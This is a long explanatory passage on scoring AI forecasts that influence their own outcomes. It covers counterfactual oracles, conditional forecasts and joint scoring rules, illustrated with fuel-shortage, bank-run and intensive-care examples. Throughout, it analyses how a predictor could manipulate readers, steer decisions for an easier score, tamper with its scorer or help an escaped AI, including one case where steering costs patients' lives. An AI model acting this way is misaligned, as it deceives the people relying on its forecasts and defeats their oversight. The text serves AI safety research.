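The model also treats the probability *before* publication as the truth. This makes no difference under drift, because a forecast of p leaves the probability at p, but it matters under reversion. If a candidate has a 90% chance of winning and the salaried expert publishes that number, the chance falls to 64%. The expert has followed the rule perfectly, but the forecast is wrong by 26 points. A forecast of about 78% would have matched the chance after publication. Likewise, in the original fuel example, an auditor who took the chance if no one read the forecast as the truth would push the AI to publish 50%, which would be wrong by 12 points.

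### Scoring the error without the luck

At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, Boeken and colleagues presented a way to estimate a forecast's error from outcomes alone, which the commenter and the auditor lacked. If the forecast is p and the event's chance after publication is q, the average Brier penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the first term, the event's unpredictability, gives the forecaster a reason to steer. They propose scoring the forecaster only on an estimate of the second term, the forecast's error.

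One outcome isn't enough to separate the two, but two outcomes are. Suppose the fuel AI publishes the same forecast p in two similar towns, whose drivers respond in the same way but independently. Let y₁ and y₂ record whether each town runs short. The penalty is

(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

Each factor averages f(p) − p, and because the outcomes are independent, the product averages (f(p) − p)², which no longer includes the outcome's unpredictability. An AI that announces that a shortage is certain now has an average penalty of 0.18², or about 0.03, while one that publishes 0.70 has an average penalty of zero. In the bank-run example, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all have an average penalty of zero, so the AI has no reason to prefer one over the others.

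With n outcomes, a share m of which are shortages, the general formula is (m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1). The subtracted term corrects for the gap that luck alone would produce between m and the true probability. Boeken and colleagues prove that the method rewards correct forecasts whenever one exists, even with a small sample, because only the average matters to a forecaster that maximises its expected score. They give a similar formula for outcomes measured on a continuous scale. The theorems about proper scoring rules don't apply to this method because they define a scoring rule as one that grades each forecast on a single outcome.

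The method has a weakness when the repeated cases share a cause that the forecaster cannot foresee. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance of a refinery strike. The chance of a shortage in each town is 0.9 with a strike and 0.5 without one. A forecast of 0.70 is right on average, but its expected penalty is 0.2², or 0.04, because it is too low for both towns if there is a strike and too high for both if there isn't. If the AI could cause a certain shortage, with or without the strike, by wording its bulletin alarmingly, it could forecast 1 and reduce the penalty to zero. The AI would again have an incentive to make the world more predictable, this time by outweighing the effects of whatever it doesn't know. The proof excludes this by assuming that the forecaster knows exactly how outcomes respond to its forecasts.

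Other researchers have changed the question or the number of forecasters instead of the formula. Impossibility results also exist for forecasts conditional on what readers decide to do, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) responds to them by making predictors compete. Scoring by repeated outcomes is possible only for events that repeat. A bank that uses the same credit model for many borrowers can compare how similar ones fared. A newspaper that asks whether a particular bank will fail next month gets only one outcome, from which no formula can determine the forecast's error.

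## Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A single outcome is enough to score a forecast fairly if the forecast did not influence that outcome. A developer can therefore use an ordinary proper scoring rule and apply it only to forecasts that nobody sees before the outcome is known. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the *counterfactual oracle* on this principle. People read nearly all of its answers, and those answers receive no score. Occasionally, a random draw hides an answer until the outcome is known, and the developer scores only these hidden answers.

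### From question to reward

Each question starts a new episode, which runs as follows.

1. The operators ask about a quantity F that they can measure later, such as whether there is a fuel shortage next week (1 if there is, 0 if there isn't).
2. The oracle gives an answer o, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random draw hides the answer with a small probability ε. Call this event H.
4. If H doesn't happen, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
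5. If H happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, takes its value from a source that the operators chose in advance, and pays the oracle a proper score. Then the episode ends.

The reward is

R = I_H × s(F, o),

where I_H is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 otherwise, and s(F, o) is the score of the answer o against the outcome F. The average reward for answering o is therefore

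ε × E[s(F, o) | H],

which is the probability of hiding multiplied by the average score in the hidden cases. The oracle can't change ε. It can't change F in the hidden cases either, because nobody has read o. This puts it in the same position as McCarthy's weatherman, so under a proper rule its best answer is the average value of F given H. For a yes-or-no question, that is the chance of the event when the answer goes unread.

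In the fuel example, with ε = 0.01 and the Brier score, the average reward for a forecast p is

−0.01 × [0.25 + (p − 0.50)²].

The score no longer depends on the response function, so the best forecast is 0.50 however strongly drivers would react to it. The AI gains nothing by issuing a bulletin alarming enough to cause a shortage, because its reward is zero in every week when drivers read the bulletin.

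*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same thing with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram includes two versions of the world, one where the answer is read and one where it isn't. The answer affects the world where it is read, but only the other world affects the reward. Since no path runs from the answer through the world to the reward, the AI has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

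The operators can ask several questions in one episode and add up the scores, as long as a single draw determines whether all the answers are hidden or none are. A bad answer to one question then can't make the others easier, so the oracle gains nothing from a bribe like Emily's. The operators can also let the oracle name the most likely value of some quantity and give its probability, but the Brier score doesn't work here, because the oracle could name an impossible value, give it a probability of zero and score perfectly. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require a rule under which an honest forecaster's average score rises with the probability of the named value. One such rule gives a score of 2o − o² if the named value occurs and −o² if it doesn't, where o is the stated probability. An honest forecaster then averages q² when the chance is q.

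Their other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, must pick from a short list of answers that its developers consider safe. But people read every answer, so it can still make its own predictions come true.

### What the operators have to guarantee

The argument depends on the draw being truly random. The post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the design in machine-learning terms: the model keeps learning while people use it, but only from a random selection of cases, whose outcomes it could not influence. The post quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who points out that if the model cannot predict the draw, it cannot tell which cases it will learn from. A model that could tell might answer honestly when nobody would read the answer and say anything at all when somebody would, without losing any reward.

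The draw must also be independent of the event. Suppose operators hid the bulletin only in quiet weeks, when the chance of a shortage was 0.30. The oracle would learn to answer 0.30, which is correct given H but wrong for an ordinary week in which nobody reads the bulletin.

The oracle's reward must be limited to a single episode. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the post that announced the design, imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same manipulative message. Somebody would eventually read the message, however often the draw hid it, and the oracle could then seize unlimited reward. Armstrong replied that an oracle rewarded for only one episode would gain nothing from this, because the episode ends before anyone reads the message. When told that he was assuming a well-behaved AI, he answered that developers specify the reward and so can, at least in theory, limit it to one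 episode.

Developers also need a learning method that does not favor success across episodes. A commenter on the post about online learning described a method that scrambles the model's parameters only when it fails an episode. Over a long run, the models that survive will tend to be ones that make their own future questions easy, even though the developer scored each episode separately. Ordinary gradient descent has no obvious mechanism like this. But if a model somehow came to pursue success across episodes, asking it about a world where nobody reads its answer would not make it harmless, because, as Hudson and Treutlein note, it could distort its answers to get an easier stream of questions. They compare it to a person arguing about whether Harry Potter could beat Superman, who may choose his side to impress his friends even though the fight is imaginary.

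A hidden answer must stay hidden, and the scoring system must resist tampering. The post on online learning recommends keeping the answer in a protected store and scoring it with a simple measure of its distance from the recorded outcome. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the scoring system is still a physical machine that a capable oracle could attack. The reply was that this risk seems much smaller than the risk when people read the answer before it is scored. That seems right for a fuel forecaster, but it is less reassuring for the arbitrarily intelligent oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke set out to make safe, because they simply assume that it cannot manipulate the automatic scorer.

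Finally, the operators must be able to measure the outcome even when they haven't seen the answer. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, they learn something only if they test the treatment whenever the draw hides the answer. In *Contest*, a 2019 post, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such oracles and showed how to build a question from a commitment of this kind. In his example, a funder wants to know which of a million AI safety projects to support. The funder commits that, if the answer stays hidden, it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival. The oracle can give useful advice only because the funder is willing to spend a year's money on two random teams.

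### A true answer about a week that didn't happen

The fuel oracle correctly puts the chance of a shortage at 0.50 if nobody reads its answer. Once drivers read that answer, the chance rises to 0.62, so the forecast they have is 12 percentage points too low.

More training won't make the published predictions accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of their 26 invented companies, which would earn from 0 to 25 if nobody saw a prediction. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden predictions but not on the published ones. For a company that would have earned v, the trained network predicts v, but publishing that prediction raises the profit to 1.3v. Across the 26 companies, a fully trained network's squared error on published predictions averages about 19, so it typically misses by more than 4 on profits that would have averaged 12.5 without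 publication.

The error is the effect of publishing the answer. For an eclipse or next week's rain, that effect is zero, so the method loses no accuracy. The method can also be useful when the effect is large, if readers want to know what will happen unless they act. For example, a hospital deciding which discharged patients need extra care wants each patient's chance of returning without it. The counterfactual oracle provides that number if staff who see no forecast give only the usual care, and the number is still useful if the extra care then makes it wrong. In the Covid example, where no published forecast can be correct, the counterfactual oracle gives a health minister the necessary warning that a wave is certain, since there would be no distancing without a forecast.

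The method doesn't give readers the probability they need when the outcome depends on how other readers react. A driver deciding whether to fill up today wants to know how likely a shortage is now that thousands of others have read the same bulletin. A depositor wants to know whether the bank will survive after a newspaper publishes a forecast about it. Suppose the chance of a run would be 0.20 if nobody read a forecast. The counterfactual oracle publishes 0.20, and the chance falls to about 0.16, so the depositor gets a slightly wrong number. However, scoring the oracle only on what happens when nobody reads its forecast leaves just one correct answer, whereas a stable predictor could have settled on 0.9 and helped cause a run.

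Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. The people asking know they will read it, so the premise is false and the answer "describes the wrong world". But Heitzig also sees a danger in asking for a forecast that stays true once published. There may be several such forecasts, and a system that picks among them is making a decision that affects its readers' lives.

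Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. The oracle reports the smallest interval that contains both the chance when it gives no answer and the chance that results whichever part of the interval readers act on. Suppose that raising the forecast never lowers the chance or makes it jump, and that readers given a range never react more extremely than they would to some single number in it. Heitzig proves that the interval then runs from the chance with no answer to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. The fuel oracle would report "between 0.50 and 0.70". If drivers act on any number in that range, the resulting chance is between 0.62 and 0.70.

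The counterfactual oracle's answer is thus one end of Heitzig's interval, and the stable forecast is the other. The interval is sound, but it can leave out other forecasts that would also come true. In Heitzig's example, investors read a forecast of a startup's success, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be self-fulfilling. The founder would learn very little from a range that includes them all. Heitzig's criticism applies well to the driver and the depositor, but less well to the hospital, which wants to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast so that it can prevent it.

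### A hundred lessons from ten thousand questions

If the draw hides one answer in 100, the oracle gets about 100 scored answers from 10,000 questions. The table assumes that the questions are all alike, each with a true chance near one half, and that the oracle learns from nothing else.

| Hiding probability | Scored answers from 10,000 questions | Typical error in the estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
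| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 0.016 |

A weekly bulletin for one town would take 192 years to reach 10,000 forecasts, so the developer would have to cover many towns at once. Each scored answer must stay hidden until its question resolves, so readers have to do without it. A ten-year forecast can't be scored for ten years. Hudson and Treutlein accept that the training may be slow and expensive, and that it throws away information the oracle could have learned from.

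A developer can instead train a model on records of thousands of old shortages, none of which its answers can have influenced. Every record can be scored, and no reader goes without a forecast. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, on the website Arbital, Christiano lists the usual drawbacks: the world changes, so old data becomes less relevant, and a model may pick up coincidental patterns that later fail. The remedy is to keep collecting data while people use the system, as the random draw does. A sensible developer would probably use past records for most of the training and hidden answers to correct what has gone out of date.

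Old records also come from a time when drivers had never heard of the bulletin, whereas hidden answers come from weeks when drivers expected it and it didn't appear. And past data doesn't show what a model will do once people read its answers. With the random draw, a case that the model will learn from looks the same as one that people will read, so the model should treat them alike. This guarantees that the fuel oracle will give 0.50 in both cases, but not that 0.50 is correct in both.

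### Ways the hidden answer gets out

When the draw hides an answer, operators still want to know it. They can ask again, perhaps in other words, and read the reply. The hidden answer is then scored against a week when drivers did have a forecast, and if the same model gave both answers, they had the same forecast that is being scored. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid operators from asking a second oracle after a draw has hidden the first answer, but Hudson and Treutlein think people would do it anyway.

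In the fuel example, suppose the operators ask again in a share r of the hidden weeks, and drivers read the second answer. If the model's forecast is p, the chance of a shortage in the scored weeks is r × f(p) + (1 − r) × 0.50, and ordinary training moves p towards that chance. If the operators ask again one time in ten, the forecast settles at about 0.51. If they ask again half the time, it settles at 0.575, and publishing that forecast raises the chance of a shortage to 0.65. If they always ask again, it settles at 0.70, and the oracle has become an ordinary stable predictor. An occasional lapse does little harm here, but in a case with several fixed points, such as the bank run, frequent lapses would let the model's starting point determine whether the bank survived.

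A commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested that the oracle should assume all its future answers will stay hidden too, so that asking again would do no harm. Armstrong replied that if people ask n times, the oracle is scored on a world where all n answers were hidden, which has probability εⁿ. With ε at 1 in 100 and three attempts, that probability is one in a million, and the people in that world would probably be behaving very oddly out of frustration. He preferred a smaller ε, so that operators seldom lose an answer. But at 1 in 1,000, the oracle gets only about ten scored answers from 10,000 questions.

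The discussion of *Contest* produced a more practical remedy. Whenever a draw hides a forecast about the next N days, the operators stop using oracles for N days and compensate their clients from an insurance fund. Little would be lost with a weekly bulletin, but hiding a forecast about the next decade would mean ten years without oracles.

That remedy came from a worry about questions with open-ended answers. One entrant proposed that, a week after any hidden answer, the operators commit to writing the most useful message they could send to their past selves, and that they ask the oracle to predict that message. It might contain lottery numbers or the location of a disaster. But the entrant saw that if later operators did the same, messages could pass backwards from far in the future. A hostile AI that took over in a world where the answer stayed hidden could write one of these messages,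 and an accurate oracle would deliver it to people in the world where the answer is read. Pausing after a hidden answer breaks the chain, though it can't help if the takeover happens within the first N days. An answer that gives only the probability of a fuel shortage leaves much less room for such a message.

#### Several oracles

Other people's oracles can defeat this design even if nobody asks the same question twice. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each forecast assumes that nobody will read it but that people will read the other one. If two such oracles forecast the fuel shortage, and drivers react to whichever bulletin they can see, the correct answer for each oracle is f of the other's answer. An oracle that predicts the other will answer 0.50 will answer 0.62, and they will keep adjusting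 to each other, as in repeated retraining, until they converge on 0.70. In the bank run example, they could converge on either fixed point, 0.1 or 0.9, even though neither oracle has an incentive to ruin the bank.

A commenter on the post about online learning pointed out that this happens only because the oracles use separate draws. If one draw hid every oracle's answer in the same weeks, nobody would see any forecasts in the scored weeks. A single company could arrange this for its own models, but rivals would have to cooperate. A shared draw also makes the number of scored answers erratic. If 200 towns share a draw for 50 weeks, the average is still 100 scored answers out of 10,000, but there is a 60% chance of getting none, and otherwise they come in batches of 200 from the same week.

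Hudson and Treutlein conclude that only a world in which oracles do not and cannot exist would be completely free of the problem. If the imaginary world lacked only this oracle, people there would build another. But no random draw can produce a world without oracles, so nobody knows how to train for it. Answers about such a world would also be less useful. For example, Hudson and Treutlein say, they could hardly help anyone design policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI.

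#### Copies that think alike

Two oracles with a shared history can give linked answers even if neither reads the other's. Suppose copies of the same fuel oracle serve two neighbouring towns, with separate draws, and drivers who get no bulletin of their own read their neighbours'. If the copies reason like causal decision theorists, each treats the other's answer as fixed, and both end up at 0.70. A copy that reasons like an evidential decision theorist expects the other to almost certainly give the same answer as it does. If it answers 1.00, the other town's bulletin will probably be 1.00 too, which will make a shortage likely in the weeks when the draw hides its own. Its expected penalty is the same as if drivers had read its own forecast, so its best answer is again 1.00.

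| Arrangement | Forecast | Chance of a shortage once published |
|---|---|---|
| One oracle, and hidden answers stay hidden | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Operators ask again after half the hidden answers | 0.575 | 0.65 |
| Operators always ask again, or two oracles allow for each other's bulletins | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Copies that treat their own answer as evidence of the other's | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Causal and evidential theorists had the same disagreement over Charlie's embezzling colleague. Hudson and Treutlein hope that training will produce causal reasoners, but they point out that a clever evidential reasoner would give the same answers on all the training data. A shared draw would solve the problem for these two towns, because the copies' bulletins would either all be on sale or all be missing. But it does not cover every link between copies. A commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested that an oracle might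 take its own manipulative answer as evidence that earlier oracles had given similar ones. The oracle might then conclude that one of them had probably already escaped and would soon free it.

#### People who were expecting a forecast

Even if a hidden forecast never leaks, people can react to its absence. Drivers used to a weekly bulletin might suspect that the authorities were hiding bad news. If their suspicion raised the chance of a shortage in hidden weeks to 0.60, the oracle would learn to publish 0.60. That forecast would be wrong both for a town that never had a bulletin and for one that has just read it.

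*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an extreme version of this in a different kind of AI, an agent that plans its actions in an imaginary world where the input terminal people use to control it doesn't work. In simulations, the imaginary people physically attacked the agent. The agent planned for these attacks, so it behaved strangely in the real world, where the terminal worked. People are unlikely to attack a fuel oracle, but its advice to real people would also be based on how people behave when something they rely on is gone.

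Lowering ε makes this worse, because a missing bulletin causes more alarm when bulletins are rarely missing. Hudson and Treutlein suggest replacing the oracle with a simpler one, which looks more promising. The simpler oracle would predict what happens if people read a fixed, standard forecast instead of its own. The operators could probably train it with the same random draw if they published the standard forecast whenever they hid the real one. With a standard forecast of 0.50, the fuel oracle would learn to predict 0.62. Publishing 0.62 makes the chance 0.668, so the error falls from 12 points to 5. If the operators then made 0.62 the standard, the oracle would learn to predict 0.668, and repeating this would move its forecast towards 0.70. But each repetition also brings the oracle closer to being a stable predictor, and for the bank run, the initial standard forecast would determine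 which fixed point they reached.

### Judging a belief where it has no effects

For the fuel shortage, Greaves's accuracy-minded consequentialist picked 1.00 and Konek and Levinstein's test gave 0.70. The counterfactual oracle gives 0.50, because it predicts what would have happened if the forecast had made no difference.

The counterfactual oracle's scoring, like non-consequentialism, does not reward bribes. Suppose the children in the summerhouse could not read Emily's mind and would each come out with a chance of 0.8. Scored on that situation, Emily does best to believe that the visible child is there, since denying it would no longer bring anyone out. But she would also do best to give each of the others a credence of 0.8. In the actual garden, the children can read her mind, and if she believes that the visible child is there, her evidence supports 0.5 for each of the others. A non-consequentialist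 ignores a belief's effects when deciding whether it is rewarded, but not when deciding whether it is true. The effects of Emily's belief are facts about the garden, so she has to take them into account if she follows the evidence.

The counterfactual method also needs information that a case may not supply. In Greaves's example, Bob's chance of leaping across a chasm equals his confidence that he will succeed. To apply the method, we would need to know how likely he would be to succeed if his confidence had no effect on his jump. That question might have a definite answer, but Greaves's description of the case doesn't give one. Someone would have to find out how Bob jumps when he isn't thinking about it, and the result would describe a different jump from the one he is about to make.

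A non-consequentialist could still accept the oracle's 0.50 as the probability of a shortage *if nobody reads this forecast*. The evidence supports that probability, and publishing the forecast doesn't change it. The bulletin is wrong only if it drops the condition and prints "50% chance of a shortage next week". With the condition, the bulletin is true, but drivers still have to work out for themselves what other drivers will do.

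## Asking conditional questions and making predictors compete

When a forecast describes what will happen if nobody reads it, readers must work out for themselves how their reaction will change the outcome. A developer can instead ask for a *conditional forecast*, which is a set of forecasts, one for each action that people might take in response. Boeken and colleagues cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts global temperatures separately for several air pollution scenarios.

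In the fuel example, suppose the bulletin affects the chance of a shortage only by changing how many drivers fill their tanks early. If a share x of drivers do, the chance is 0.42 + 0.4x. The share is 0.2 without a bulletin and p after a forecast of p, so the response function is the same as before. The AI could publish that the chance of a shortage is 0.50 if 20% of drivers fill up early, 0.70 if 70% do, and 0.82 if they all do. All three numbers will be right however drivers react to this bulletin.

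Conditional forecasts can be correct even when no unconditional forecast can be. In the Covid example, an AI could report that a wave is certain without social distancing and impossible with it. Both forecasts stay correct after policymakers read them and impose distancing.

### What the condition has to cover

Boeken and colleagues call a question *forecast-invariant* if, given the action, the probability of the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast. Such a question has exactly one correct answer, so a predictor never has to pick among several fixed points. A question is sure to be forecast-invariant if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and the action and the outcome have no common cause.

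The fuel bulletin would break the first requirement if petrol stations also read it and ordered extra deliveries. A shortage would then be less likely after an alarming bulletin than after a calm one, even if the same number of drivers filled up. The AI could fix this by making its forecasts conditional on the stations' orders as well.

A common cause can also make the right answer to "How likely is a shortage if drivers rush to the pumps?" depend on the bulletin, though this is harder to notice. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance of a refinery strike, and that when drivers rush, the chance of a shortage is 0.9 with a strike and 0.5 without one. After a calm bulletin, drivers rush if there is a strike and not otherwise, so the chance of a shortage given a rush is 0.9. After an alarming bulletin, they rush either way, so a rush is no evidence of a strike and the chance is 0.7. Asking separately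 about weeks with and without a strike would solve the problem, but only if somebody thinks of strikes as a possible cause.

Boeken and colleagues prove that someone who knows only which things affect which can't rely on a weaker condition. If the causal diagram violates this condition, no forecast is correct for some set of probabilities that fits the diagram. They also acknowledge that the condition may be hard to justify in practice.

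Conditional forecasts work better for a decision-maker with a few options than for a crowd. A driver who reads the conditional bulletin still has to guess how many others will fill up. If the newspaper forecasting a bank run conditions on what depositors do, the question becomes trivial, because a run consists of depositors withdrawing their money. It would be more useful to ask how likely a run is if the central bank guarantees deposits and if it doesn't.

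### The forecast that nobody tests

Conditioning makes the correct answer independent of the forecast, but it doesn't give a predictor a reason to report that answer. People take only one of the possible actions, so the developer can score only the forecast for that action. The predictor can then gain by steering people towards whichever action has the most predictable outcome. For example, if traffic on one road is hard to forecast, the predictor could falsely predict a heavy jam there, so that every driver takes a more predictable road, and get a good score for its forecast of that road.

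Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* works through an example from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 paper *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*. A decision-maker wants some result, and can choose an action that gives a 0.50 chance of it or one that gives a 0.25 chance. If the predictor reports both chances truthfully, the decision-maker picks the better action, and the average log score is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693.

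If the predictor instead reports 0.20 for the better action and a truthful 0.25 for the other, the decision-maker picks the worse one. The average score is then

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The false forecast costs nothing because no outcome ever tests it.

Othman and Sandholm proved that changing the formula doesn't help, as long as it is *symmetric*, meaning that it treats all outcomes alike. No symmetric scoring rule for a single predictor can guarantee truthful forecasts about the best action to a decision-maker who always takes the action that looks best. The restriction matters because a symmetric rule doesn't require anyone to tell the predictor which outcomes are good. (The impossibility theorem for unconditional forecasts with three outcomes concerns a different problem, the size of the error in a single published forecast.)

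### An intensive-care unit

*Joint Scoring Rules* uses a hospital example to show how steering could cause harm. An intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it.

No single forecast can be correct here. After a forecast of 0.90, the unit gives extra care and 20% of the patients die. Retraining on those outcomes moves the forecast to 0.20, so the unit stops giving the extra care and 90% die, which moves the forecast back to 0.90. A predictor that maximises its score would publish exactly 0.70, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger the extra care. 90% of the patients would then die, and the predictor's average Brier score would be −0.13, compared with −0.41 for a forecast just high enough to trigger the care.

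A counterfactual oracle would publish 0.90 for these patients, and the unit would give them extra care. But the oracle would publish the same 0.90 if the extra care did nothing or did harm. To decide whether to give the care, the unit needs both conditional forecasts.

Suppose one predictor supplies both predictions, and the unit chooses whichever option has the lower predicted risk. If the predictor reports 0.90 without extra care and 0.20 with it, patients get the care and the predictor's average Brier score is −0.16. If it reports 0.90 without and 0.95 with, they don't get the care and its average score is −0.09. In the second case, 70 more of every 100 patients die, yet the predictor scores better and its record looks excellent, since it forecast a 90% death rate and 90% died.

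Ordinary gradient steps don't reward this, but *Joint Scoring Rules* lists other ways a model might come to steer. It might search through possible answers and pick the one with the best expected score, or generalise badly from historical records to a setting where it has influence. Developers or markets might also select whole models by their results, or developers might train a model without gradients.

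Even a predictor that never steers outcomes can keep making the same mistake. If it wrongly estimates at first that extra care raises the risk to 0.95, the unit never gives that care and so never collects the data that would correct the estimate. Retraining won't fix the error, just as it didn't fix the false crime forecasts in the policing example.

### Trying every action

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) solves the problem by having the decision-maker choose at random, giving every action some chance, so that any forecast might be tested. The decision-maker then divides the predictor's score by the probability of the action taken. An action with probability r is taken in a fraction r of cases, and its score is divided by r, so the two factors cancel. On average, the predictor receives the sum of its scores for all the actions,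 whichever ones its forecasts favour. It therefore gains nothing by steering the decision, and under a strictly proper scoring rule it does best by forecasting honestly for every action.

They compare the decision-maker to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the rest. But if any question might be marked, and the assistant gives more weight to those less likely to be marked, students have no reason to neglect any.

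Chen and colleagues also prove that, in a market with several experts, every action must have some chance of being taken if honest reporting is to be each expert's best strategy. If two experts disagree only about an action that the decision-maker will never take, any report has the same expected score for both. The same report is therefore best for both, and it can't match what both believe.

Even with small probabilities, the method can do serious harm in a hospital. If the unit withheld extra care from one patient in 100, then 100 of every 10,000 patients would go without it, and about 70 more would die. The weighting also makes scores erratic. With a forecast of 0.90, an untreated patient who dies contributes −1 to the weighted Brier score, and one who survives contributes −81. *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that smaller probabilities require more training data, and that people often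 can't commit to taking a terrible action even rarely. The method suits choices such as page layouts, where the worst option does little harm.

Random choice without the weighting doesn't ensure that the truth scores best. Boeken and colleagues use the 0.50 and 0.25 chances from Othman and Sandholm's example with an odder decision-maker, who takes the more predictable action (the one with the 0.25 chance) only if its forecast is at least 0.40 and the other action's forecast is at most 0.40. Even if the decision-maker chooses at random a third of the time, reporting 0.40 for both actions has a better average Brier score than the truth, about −0.22 against −0.24. Both of those forecasts are false, including the one for the action the decision-maker usually takes.

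Retraining works much better for conditional forecasts than for single forecasts when people try every action and the question is forecast-invariant. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of retraining on enough data then gives the correct conditional forecast, and further rounds leave it unchanged. In the intensive-care example, one round would give 0.90 and 0.20, and the forecast would stop alternating.

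### Paying for results or for error alone

A decision-maker who won't randomise could score the predictor by the decision-maker's own *utility*, a number that measures how good the result is. Boeken and colleagues attribute this method to a 2020 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer. If the hospital gives the predictor 1 point when a patient lives and 0 when a patient dies, the predictor earns 0.80 on average by forecasting truthfully and 0.10 by steering the unit away from extra care.

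This rewards the right choice but not accurate numbers. A predictor that reported a 50% risk with extra care and 51% without would also score 0.80, because the unit would still give the care. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small accuracy score, kept below the smallest possible difference in utility between two actions so that it can never make a worse action score higher. In the hospital the difference is 0.70, so adding half of 1 − (p − y)² stays below that limit. The predictor's best report for extra care is then 0.20.

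This method requires somebody to write down what counts as a good result, which an oracle was supposed to make unnecessary. Survival may be a simple enough criterion for one hospital decision, but few people could write a formula for a good economy or a good century. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker values, or how reliably they can report it. A predictor that earns points for survival can also gain by changing what happens to patients or what is recorded about them. Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can instead reward an expert simply for recommending the preferred action, without randomising, but this also requires a formula for the decision-maker's preferences.

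Estimating error from repeated outcomes, which removed the incentive to steer with a single forecast, also works for conditional forecasts. The developer estimates the error separately for each action and needs at least two cases for any action it scores. In the hospital, truthful forecasts have an average penalty of zero. So do the forecasts that steer the unit away from extra care, because the 0.90 they give for patients without it is correct. The penalty therefore no longer rewards the predictor for denying patients the care, but it doesn't reward recommending it either. Boeken and colleagues prove that the penalty singles out fully correct forecasts if every action has some chance of being taken, which brings back the drawback of randomising.

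### Scoring predictors against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* avoids randomisation, repeated cases and a utility formula by using at least two predictors and scoring each one relative to the others. Let a be the action taken, y the outcome, and s(p, y) an ordinary symmetric, strictly proper score. With n predictors, predictor i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ,ₐ, y) − [the sum of s(pⱼ,ₐ, y) over all the others] / (n − 1),

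where pᵢ,ₐ is its forecast for action a. With two predictors, this is one predictor's score minus the other's. The scores always add up to zero, so the competition is *zero-sum*.

An easy outcome raises every predictor's score equally, so it gives none of them an advantage. In the intensive-care unit, withholding extra care would raise two accurate predictors' scores from −0.16 to −0.09 each, but the difference between them would still be zero. The table compares the truthful pair of forecasts with the pair implying that extra care is harmful. The randomised score is a Brier score. In the last row, the rival is truthful and the unit believes the lower forecast for each option.

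| Scoring method | Reports 0.90 without care, 0.20 with | Reports 0.90 without care, 0.95 with |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| Log score | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| Randomised and weighted | −0.25 | −0.81 |
| Survival | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Survival plus half an accuracy score | 1.22 | 0.56 |
| Penalty for error alone | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score minus a truthful rival's | 0 | −0.56 |

The proof has to show that two predictors won't settle on the same lie. A pair of reports is an *equilibrium* if neither predictor could improve its average score by changing only its own report. Each predictor can guarantee itself zero by copying the other, and the two scores add up to zero, so both average zero in any equilibrium. If either predictor could switch to a report that earns a positive average score against the other's, the pair is not an equilibrium.

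The proof then needs a rule for what the decision-maker does when predictors disagree. In the main theorem, the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. Suppose both predictors claim that extra care raises the risk to 0.95. If one switches to the true 0.20, the unit gives the care, and that predictor outscores its rival by 0.75², or 0.56. Now suppose one predictor claims that the risk without extra care is only 0.10. The unit withholds the care, and a rival that reports the true 0.90 scores 0.64 higher, because its less favourable report doesn't change the decision. A truthful rival can therefore beat a predictor that makes the best action look worse than it is or a worse action look better than the best one. As a result, in every equilibrium the unit gives the care and both predictors report 0.20 for it.

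The rule is hard to stick to because a decision-maker who receives conflicting forecasts has to discard the less hopeful one, and may not want to. *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that, with two predictors, averaging the forecasts also works for decision-makers with ordinary preferences, such as those who maximise expected utility.

Averaging can fail with more predictors. Suppose twelve predictors all forecast a 0.90 chance of death without extra care and certain death with it. If one of them instead reported 0 with care and 1 without, the averages would still be 0.92 with care and 0.91 without, so the unit would go on withholding it. No predictor can do better by changing its forecasts alone, so all twelve can keep giving false ones. If the unit instead picks one predictor at random and follows its forecasts, a dissenter has a one-in-twelve chance of exposing the others. The paper proves that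 this rule works for any number of predictors.

Hudson also proves that a symmetric score can guarantee truthful forecasts for the best action, whatever the decision-maker's preferences, only if it is zero-sum, apart from an added amount that depends only on the other predictors' reports. This holds whichever decision rule the score is paired with. A developer therefore can't get the same protection by buying forecasts from two companies and rewarding each for its own accuracy. If both predictors said that extra care is harmful, each would score −0.09, and either one would lower its score to −0.16 by disagreeing.

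#### Long lists of actions

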